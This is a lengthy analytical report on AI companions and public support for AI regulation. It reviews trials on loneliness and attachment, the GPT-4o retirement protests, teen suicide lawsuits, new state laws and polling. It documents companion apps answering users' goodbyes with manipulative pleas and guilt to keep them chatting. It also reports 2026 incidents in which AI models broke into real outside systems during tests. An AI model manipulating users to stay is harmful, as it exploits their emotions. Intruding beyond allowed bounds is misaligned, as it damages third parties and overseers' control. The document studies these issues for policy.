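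The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 47% of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot", so most young users do not seem infatuated with it.

### A product that seems to care

Unlike a feed, which shows people other users' posts, a companion replies to them, asks how their day went and may remember what they said last week. In the Elon survey, 36% of the people who used AI in these personal ways agreed that it cares about their well-being, and 38% said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer talk to it, according to a summary by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). Companions thus encourage the belief that a system acts in the user's interest. In the Chinese survey, this was the only form of trust associated with lower perceived risk.

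A warning about a feed criticises a company. A warning about a companion can sound like criticism of a friend, or of the user for needing one, so we might expect users to reject it. But many of them already have doubts. More than a third of the people in the Elon survey said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, and a majority expected AI to make society lonelier. One in five had asked an AI whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. (An assistant that tends to agree with its users is a poor judge of that.)

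The wider public is even warier. In June 2026, 39% of American adults told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). The public has noticed the possible harm, although a user may believe that it happens only to other people.

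### Loneliness after a chat and after a month

The clearest benefits appear within minutes or days. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which one conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Daily use also reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help, so people can overlook a benefit as well as a harm.

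Longer trials have had less consistent results. One compared a chatbot with a human stranger. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes that trial, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the effect sizes. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellness app for students. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which OpenAI and MIT compared different ways of using ChatGPT.

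| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 first-term students | 2 weeks | Texting another student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Loneliness fell 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal and 9% with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on social health or relationships |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students at several institutions | 6 weeks | No app | Loneliness fell faster with the app; positive mood was 0.33 SD higher at the end |
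| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | Differences in loneliness of about 0.05 SD or less |

The UBC comparison may have put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students had met their human partners briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The chatbot improved students' mood but did not make them less lonely. The Replika trial was too small to detect an effect much below 0.4 SD. The Flourish trial shows that an app can help, but students in the comparison group had no app, so some of the gain may come from doing something daily and expecting it to work.

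In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On average, they became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than their answers at the start would predict. However, participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, and a lonely month may lead people to chat more. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

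*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more likely to have included such people. It surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, a link accounted for statistically mostly by their spending less time with other people in person. But the effects were only 0.02 to 0.03 SD, and use and well-being were both measured in the second survey, so unhappiness could have come first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

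The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from people who mostly used it for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, half of 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the two-week group, who also saw people in person more often. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The two-week group's overall mood did not improve. Two weeks later, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

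When someone asks an AI a quick question instead of a colleague, the harm is almost purely diffuse. Nobody misses the two-minute chat the question would have started. By the formula for comparing days with and without a product, one user would need about 1,570 of each to detect an effect of 0.10 SD.

### Wanting more and liking less

Research on addiction distinguishes the pleasure people get from something (liking) from the urge to have it again (wanting). The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep betting after it stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI companions can also separate wanting from liking.

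The researchers found an adjustment to the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an open AI model, that made it friendlier. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this adjustment, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others politics. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100, except where it gives standard deviations (SDs).

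| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +11 at first, +4 by the twentieth session | Gap shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Gap shrank |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant | Measured at the end |

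People became more attached to the warm versions even as they found them somewhat less appealing, and the warmth did not improve anyone's health. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, about twice the rate among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once.

Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people also feel sad at the end of a holiday. This sadness rose for every version, including the cold ones, and mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI.

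Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show this pattern by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

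Talking to an AI about personal matters left people's emotional health 0.06 SD worse than talking to it about politics. That difference is as large as Facebook's average effect in the biggest trial of logging off the site. But people who discussed personal matters did no worse than those who had talked to the AI only once, so the political conversations may simply have done more good.

People liked a moderately warm version best and also became most attached to it. This version was somewhat warmer than the typical model released in 2025. Very warm versions put people off. A company that adjusted its model to suit users' first impressions would therefore tend to move toward the version that produced the most attachment, even if nobody intended it.

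### Making it hard to leave

Engagement optimization means designing or tuning a product so that people spend more time on it or return more often. It is usually hard to distinguish from improving the product, since people also spend longer on things they enjoy. The two are easier to tell apart when a user says goodbye, because the user has signaled that they want to stop.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Manipulative replies, such as a plea not to leave, followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The paper's average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it gives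 31%.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
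| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, sounds large because hardly anyone stayed after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Among the participants who wrote back and whose messages the researchers examined, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

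This is good evidence that some companions keep users talking in ways that do not benefit the users. It is weaker evidence that companies planned this, because a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce clinging characters without being instructed to. But companies can easily check for such replies, and several of these apps earn more when people stay longer. The tactic may not be good business. In another of the experiments, manipulative replies made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. Users can see and complain about a plea not to leave, unlike a slow loss of human contact.

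### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Some said they had lost a friend. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), people described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless".

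Grief was only part of users' reaction to losing GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around the model's habits, or resented that a company they paid had taken away their choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

OpenAI gave way within days and restored GPT-4o for paying users. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, and users who did not pay could not choose the model. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

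People attached to GPT-4o had enough at stake to organise, unlike most users of a product. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme and found that 11% concerned collective action and nearly 10% users' rights and AI governance. These users wanted limits on what OpenAI could do, mainly to stop it from taking GPT-4o away. A regulator who concluded that people became too attached to GPT-4o could have expected these users to object.

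### From deaths to laws

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied causing his death. More families sued both companies. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

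The deaths gave reporters and legislators specific events to respond to, much as Molly Russell's death had with social media, but this time they responded far sooner. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The next month, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, California enacted SB 243. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's first companion law, which took effect that November, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

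By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), though nine of the laws take effect only in 2027. On 28 October, New York's governor signed a stricter law for users under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law bans a dozen features and that the state could seek to shut down a chatbot that breaks it. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor complained in a memo about chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users stay. De Freitas and colleagues had documented these manipulative goodbyes a year earlier.

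### What the rules do for adults

| Rule | Status | What it offers adults |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | In force since November 2025 | A reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human; a procedure for suicidal users |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice that the chatbot is an AI, where this is unclear; a procedure for suicidal users |
| New York's second law | From January 2027 | No protection of their own |
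| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | A reminder to pause after two hours; a ban on designing for dependence; an easy way to leave |

The American laws protect adults from deception and suicide, but hardly at all from dependence. Most people with an AI companion already know it is software, so they learn nothing from being reminded. On an average day, even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial would not have chatted long enough to see a reminder that appears every three hours. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to curb unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, whatever the user's age, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

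Lawsuits follow the same pattern. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it, in Levy's summary, of hurting children and deceiving adults.

New York's second law was written for children but may also affect adults. It covers simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided. Companies must check users' ages, and Brinsa notes that adults will get the children's version until they prove they are adults. If many decline to do so, the law could change more adult conversations than any law written for adults.

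China's draft is the main exception. It would forbid companies to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and would require a companion to stop when the user asks to leave. But it would also require companies to assess how dependent each user is and intervene in serious cases. Companies would have to analyse people's most private conversations to do this, which is a large loss of privacy for the sake of detecting a harm that may be small.

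### The case for letting adults choose

Some people have nobody else to talk to. One respondent in the Elon survey was isolated by ill health and relied on AI for company, and another had no friends and enjoyed the conversation. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a review of 70 studies in which isolation, loneliness and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher chance of early death, and points out that doctors cannot prescribe friends. The students in the UBC trial did better with a human partner, but for someone who is housebound, the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation at all.

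It is still unclear whether companions help such people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total, and the combined estimate is compatible with anything from a huge benefit to considerable harm. This uncertainty justifies running better trials, but it is a poor reason to stop adults from deciding for themselves, especially when the month-long trials have not found serious average harm.

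Crisis procedures can also do harm. Another Elon respondent valued AI as a place to express suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Responding to such feelings with a helpline number may save some people but lead others to stop confiding in anyone.

The main objection is that using the product may create the desire for it. If a month with a warm AI makes people want more AI company, that desire does not show that the company is good for them. But people acquire many tastes through use, including for novels and church, and the state does not usually question those tastes. The objection is stronger when people want the product more but enjoy it less, a pattern the British trial found only to a modest degree. Friends and relatives may also lose something if companion users see less of them.

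A stronger concern is that the company controls the companion. It can make the companion clingy, change its personality or withdraw it, as GPT-4o's users discovered. This is a better reason to limit the company's conduct than to limit the relationship. An adult who wants an AI friend gives up very little if the law stops the companion from begging them to stay. Some people enjoy a possessive character in a romance, and a rule could let them ask for one.

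## Public support for AI oversight and alignment measures

Most Americans who use AI frequently want more regulation of it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less. Among frequent users, 62% want more, as do 57% of people who say they love the technology. These results count against the idea that people rarely demand oversight of products they find convenient, because frequent users would then be among the last to want regulation.

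In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The figure was 73% among daily users and 76% among people who never use AI.

Frequent users feel calmer about AI. Navigator found that 26% of them were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who use AI rarely or never, a gap the affect heuristic would predict. But their support for regulation is only four points below that of the public as a whole. People can evidently feel good about AI and still want oversight, much as respondents in the 2013 risk survey wanted safer cars.

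Concern about AI has not faded as its use has spread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's launch, and the figure has barely changed since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots grew from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. If pleasant experiences with chatbots made AI in general seem safe, we might expect concern to have fallen. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026.

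The size of the majority for regulation depends on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Support was 20 points higher than in Navigator's poll. One likely reason is that 22% of Navigator's respondents wanted neither more regulation nor less, and a question about support or opposition has no such middle option. "Independent safety standards" may also sound more appealing than "regulation".

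Many people who want regulation doubt that anyone will do it well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, based on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. People who expect regulation to fail have less reason to vote for a candidate who promises it.

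### What people would give up for safety

People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so studies that make them choose are more informative. The broadest is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level.

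Proposals that put safety first won roughly 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first. These figures understate the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers combined the features at random, as is usual in such experiments, the safety-first proposal won about six times in ten when the aims differed, which is a clear majority but well short of 86%.

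The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was not statistically significant, although China was among the countries where people most strongly agreed that AI needs regulation. People who thought AI would affect them personally put more weight on safety, and left-right ideology made no difference.

Even this experiment did not ask anyone to give up money or a useful product, though two studies of privacy come closer to doing so. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) had 1,999 American users of AI assistants choose between imaginary subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by dividing its effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price. Keeping human reviewers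 out of conversations was worth $11.20 a month by this measure.

That is probably too high. The plans were imaginary, and Zou's estimate leaves out the occasions when people rejected both plans, which may be when they were least willing to pay. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users in the survey had a paid plan of any kind. (Zou works for Profound, a company that sells marketing software.)

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes a paid experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. People who used AI personalisation bid more than those who avoided it, although theory predicted they would bid less because they seemed less worried about privacy. Across the whole sample, the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. At least some people who like a convenient service will therefore pay for protection, provided that it is certain.

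No company can guarantee that an AI system will always act as people intend, and much of the benefit of a safer system would go to people other than the buyer. If one user out of a hundred million pays extra for an assistant that is less likely to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is hardly any safer. The same user could sensibly refuse to pay and still vote for a law that applies to every company. How much people will pay for a safer assistant is therefore a poor measure of how much they want oversight of shared risks.

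### A common opinion but a low priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people want government to deal with. Navigator measures it by asking people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about the same as the share for crime or taxes. No other issue grew as much over the year.

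At 21%, AI was still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Since everyone could choose five issues, AI received only about 4% of all choices, and many of those who chose it may have put it fourth or fifth.

Voters rank AI low when polls compare it with other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues. The organisation that commissioned the poll campaigns on AI, so it had no obvious reason to make the issue look unimportant. After the November midterm elections, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI again came last, with 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten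 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

| Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Do you want more regulation? (October) | 66% |
| Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? (October) | 21% |
| What drove your vote? (November) | 1% |

The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may tell a pollster that the economy decided their vote, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may name the cost of living. But the gap between 66% and 1% is too large for such answers to explain most of it. The great majority of voters favour AI regulation but do not choose a candidate over it.

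### What the midterms measured

Voters decided 41 local ballot contests about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. According to Mills, the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

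These results are compatible with the 1%. Voters choosing a candidate have to weigh AI against dozens of other issues, such as grocery prices, but a ballot measure covers a single issue, so even people who care only slightly about it can vote on it. Low salience therefore matters less where people can vote on an issue separately. However, places that hold such votes are not typical, because someone there must already have proposed a data centre or organised against one.

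Opposition to data centres is also a poor guide to how people feel about the products that run in them. People living near a data centre can see it, and they may worry about their water and electricity while people far away get most of the benefit. An AI assistant's possible harms are invisible and fall partly on the person enjoying it. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told people in focus groups that data centres also support services such as GPS and Netflix. Some replied that those already worked well and asked why anyone needed more, objecting to expansion while defending the convenience they already had.

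The AI industry's political spending had mixed results. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and prominent technology investors, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in August 2025. A rival network, Public First, favours tighter rules and has received $1 million from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Unlike Uber and TikTok, which had called on their users, these groups relied on money.

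In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced the spending through federal records. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost and later launched the organisation that commissioned the September poll. By late October, contested general election races accounted for only 5% of the networks' direct spending. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become.

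*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated, but many Republicans without such support also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits opposition to data centres in key races. That is plausible where a few thousand votes could decide the result, but the polls give little reason to think that AI moved many votes nationally. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats spent $4 million on advertisements that tested anxiety about AI in four swing districts. Comparing those districts with similar ones would be a better test of AI's effect on votes than comparing winners with losers.

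Politicians may respond to an issue before it decides elections. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had become more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of growing public resistance, but he had not seen either governor's private polling.

### Did the 2026 incidents supply the missing event?

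In 2026, AI produced several newsworthy events, which diffuse harms lack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

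In the social amplification framework, these incidents had high signal value. They caused far less damage than many ordinary cyberattacks, but they suggested that the companies building AI could not always control it. The companies also reported the incidents themselves, so the news was hard to dismiss as campaigners' exaggeration. Lundgren and Tallberg compare opinion on AI with opinion on nuclear energy, where salient events have strongly affected people's views on regulation.

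The timing suggests that the incidents may have made AI more salient. Navigator's figure rose by 4 points in the eight months to August and by 10 points in the next two. However, most of the midterm campaign, with its disputes over data centres, also fell in those two months. Navigator did not ask people why they had chosen AI, so the incidents may have caused much of the increase or very little.

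Opinions themselves changed less. In February, before the incidents, 63% of people in a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found 64%. The questions differed, and Pew let people say they were unsure, which 16% did. Among the rest, 75% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about 66% of those who answered AP-NORC's question, so the polls show no sign of a jump. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Support for more regulation rose in Navigator's polls, but only from 60% in December to 66% in October.

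If the incidents had an effect, they mostly made people who were already worried treat AI as more urgent. That would still be important, because these people already had opinions about AI but little sense of urgency. But attention can fade quickly, and the October poll came only weeks after the last disclosure. A poll in spring 2027 would better show whether the change lasted.

The incidents also drew attention to the danger of AI acting against its makers' wishes. A model breaking into a company's network is an obvious example, but people learn nothing from it about lost skills, flattery or attachment to an AI companion. For those harms, the main events have been the deaths of teenagers and the lawsuits that followed, which concern only the most severe cases.

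### Which harms people have in mind

Most polls cannot show how many people want oversight because of everyday dependence on AI, because they combine it with other harms. Navigator asked respondents to choose their top two concerns from a list:

| Concern | Share who chose it | What it combined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 44% | Cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons, AI threatening humanity |
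| The economy | 35% | Job losses, a stock market bubble, a possible crash |
| Society | 35% | Fake content, dependence on AI, students failing to develop skills |

Someone who chose "society" may have been thinking only of fake videos, so the share who worry mainly about dependence could be from almost nothing to 35%. The first row has the same problem, since a person afraid of telephone scams and one afraid of human extinction would give the same answer. A headline that 44% put "AI safety" first would be only very loosely accurate.

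Even just after the warnings about rogue agents, more Americans worried about misuse of AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. But when the same poll asked about loss of control in another way, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% expected people to keep little or no control over it.

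Fear for jobs is even more common. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But narrow self-interest does not seem to explain support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between occupations, so people in safer jobs may be worried about their children's prospects or the economy as a whole.

By contrast, few people report that chatbots have harmed them. Gottfried and colleagues asked users whether chatbots helped or hurt several parts of their lives. They reported the results as shares of all adults, which the table converts into rough shares of the 49% who use chatbots.

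| Part of life | Users who say chatbots help | Users who say chatbots hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 10% |
| Being informed | 57% | 10% |
| Creativity | 43% | 22% |
| Happiness | 16% | 10% |
| Relationships | 12% | 14% |

These answers cannot show whether chatbots harm people, since users are bad at detecting small effects, but they suggest that personal harm is not the main reason most users want regulation. Among all adults, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 11% say chatbots hurt their creativity, and no more than 7% report harm to any other part of life in the table. Although 31% expect AI to affect them negatively in future, they could be thinking of unemployment as easily as dependence.

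Distrust of technology companies may also contribute to support for regulation. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call it a key predictor of wanting regulation, and found that 71% of Americans do not trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation once they accounted for perceived risk, knowledge of AI and other factors. Distrust may still increase support indirectly, by making people see more danger in AI. The two surveys also asked about different things, so their findings may conflict less than they appear to.

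The claim that users rarely demand oversight is therefore wrong about AI in general, but it may still hold for the harms it was meant to describe, which users experience as convenience. Users want someone to stop criminals from misusing AI, protect workers and keep powerful systems under control. There is much less evidence that they want protection from their own pleasant and useful conversations with an assistant.

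### Two tests of messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In the study, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

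Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, came last. They were worst or second-worst in most groups but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages but shows little about how well any of them works. One theme would have come first and another last even if all 18 messages, or none, had made people eager to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a theme. One badly received sentence about AI as a therapist pulled the average for mental health down from about neutral.

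Trippenbach and colleagues openly advocate mobilising the public, and several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy. That does not invalidate their ranking, but some of their own findings make mobilisation look harder. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat from AI with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, much as many adults treat their phone use as a private failing. A message about jobs can therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still lead people to retrain rather than sign a petition.

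The test also took place in October 2025, before the events of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly partly because people had nothing familiar to relate it to. They contrast it with nuclear war, which people could picture in 1983 because they had seen what happened to Hiroshima. By that reasoning, news of AI models breaking into real companies should have made loss of control easier to imagine. Only repeating the test would show whether it now ranks higher.

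Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk about extinction diverts attention from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say. Across three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or no headlines. They then rated what AI could do, how likely this was and how much it would matter.

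Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People judged immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

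Both teams found that catastrophe is a secondary concern for most people, but they measured different effects of talking about it. A warning about catastrophe can do worse than messages about children and still make its readers more worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want attention may do better talking about jobs, while those who want people to take loss of control seriously may have to mention it. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they took any action. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extinction warnings might still affect research funding or regulators' attention, even if they do not distract individual readers.

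### From everyday harms to alignment measures

Alignment measures are rules and practices meant to make AI systems act as people intend, and to check that they do. The public already supports them in general terms. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. But few people care enough about such measures to make them a condition of their vote. Trippenbach and colleagues propose drawing on people's stronger concern about jobs and children. They argue that if people mobilise over these issues, AI will become a bigger political issue, and this will create demand for broader rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

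Whether this would work depends on which rules people's worries lead to. The table gives one plausible set of pairings, based on judgment rather than survey results.

| Worry | Rules it most directly supports | Would they check that AI acts as people intend? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining, limits on layoffs | No |
| Data centres | Local bans or conditions on building | No |
| Children's attachment to chatbots | Age checks, bans on manipulative replies | Partly, and mainly for minors |
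| Criminals' use of AI | Limits on access, tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests | Partly |
| Loss of control | Testing before release, incident reports | Yes |

Job loss, the worry that motivates people most, is among the furthest from alignment. In the argument about gradual disempowerment, losing work is how people lose influence, but a retraining programme would not show whether an AI system can be trusted. In Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so someone who worries a lot about bias or lost jobs does not necessarily worry about losing control of AI. In their first experiment, headlines about catastrophe also raised concern about immediate harms, but the effect was no longer significant in the third. If concern about catastrophe does so little to raise concern about immediate harms, it would be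 unwise to assume that the reverse effect is strong.

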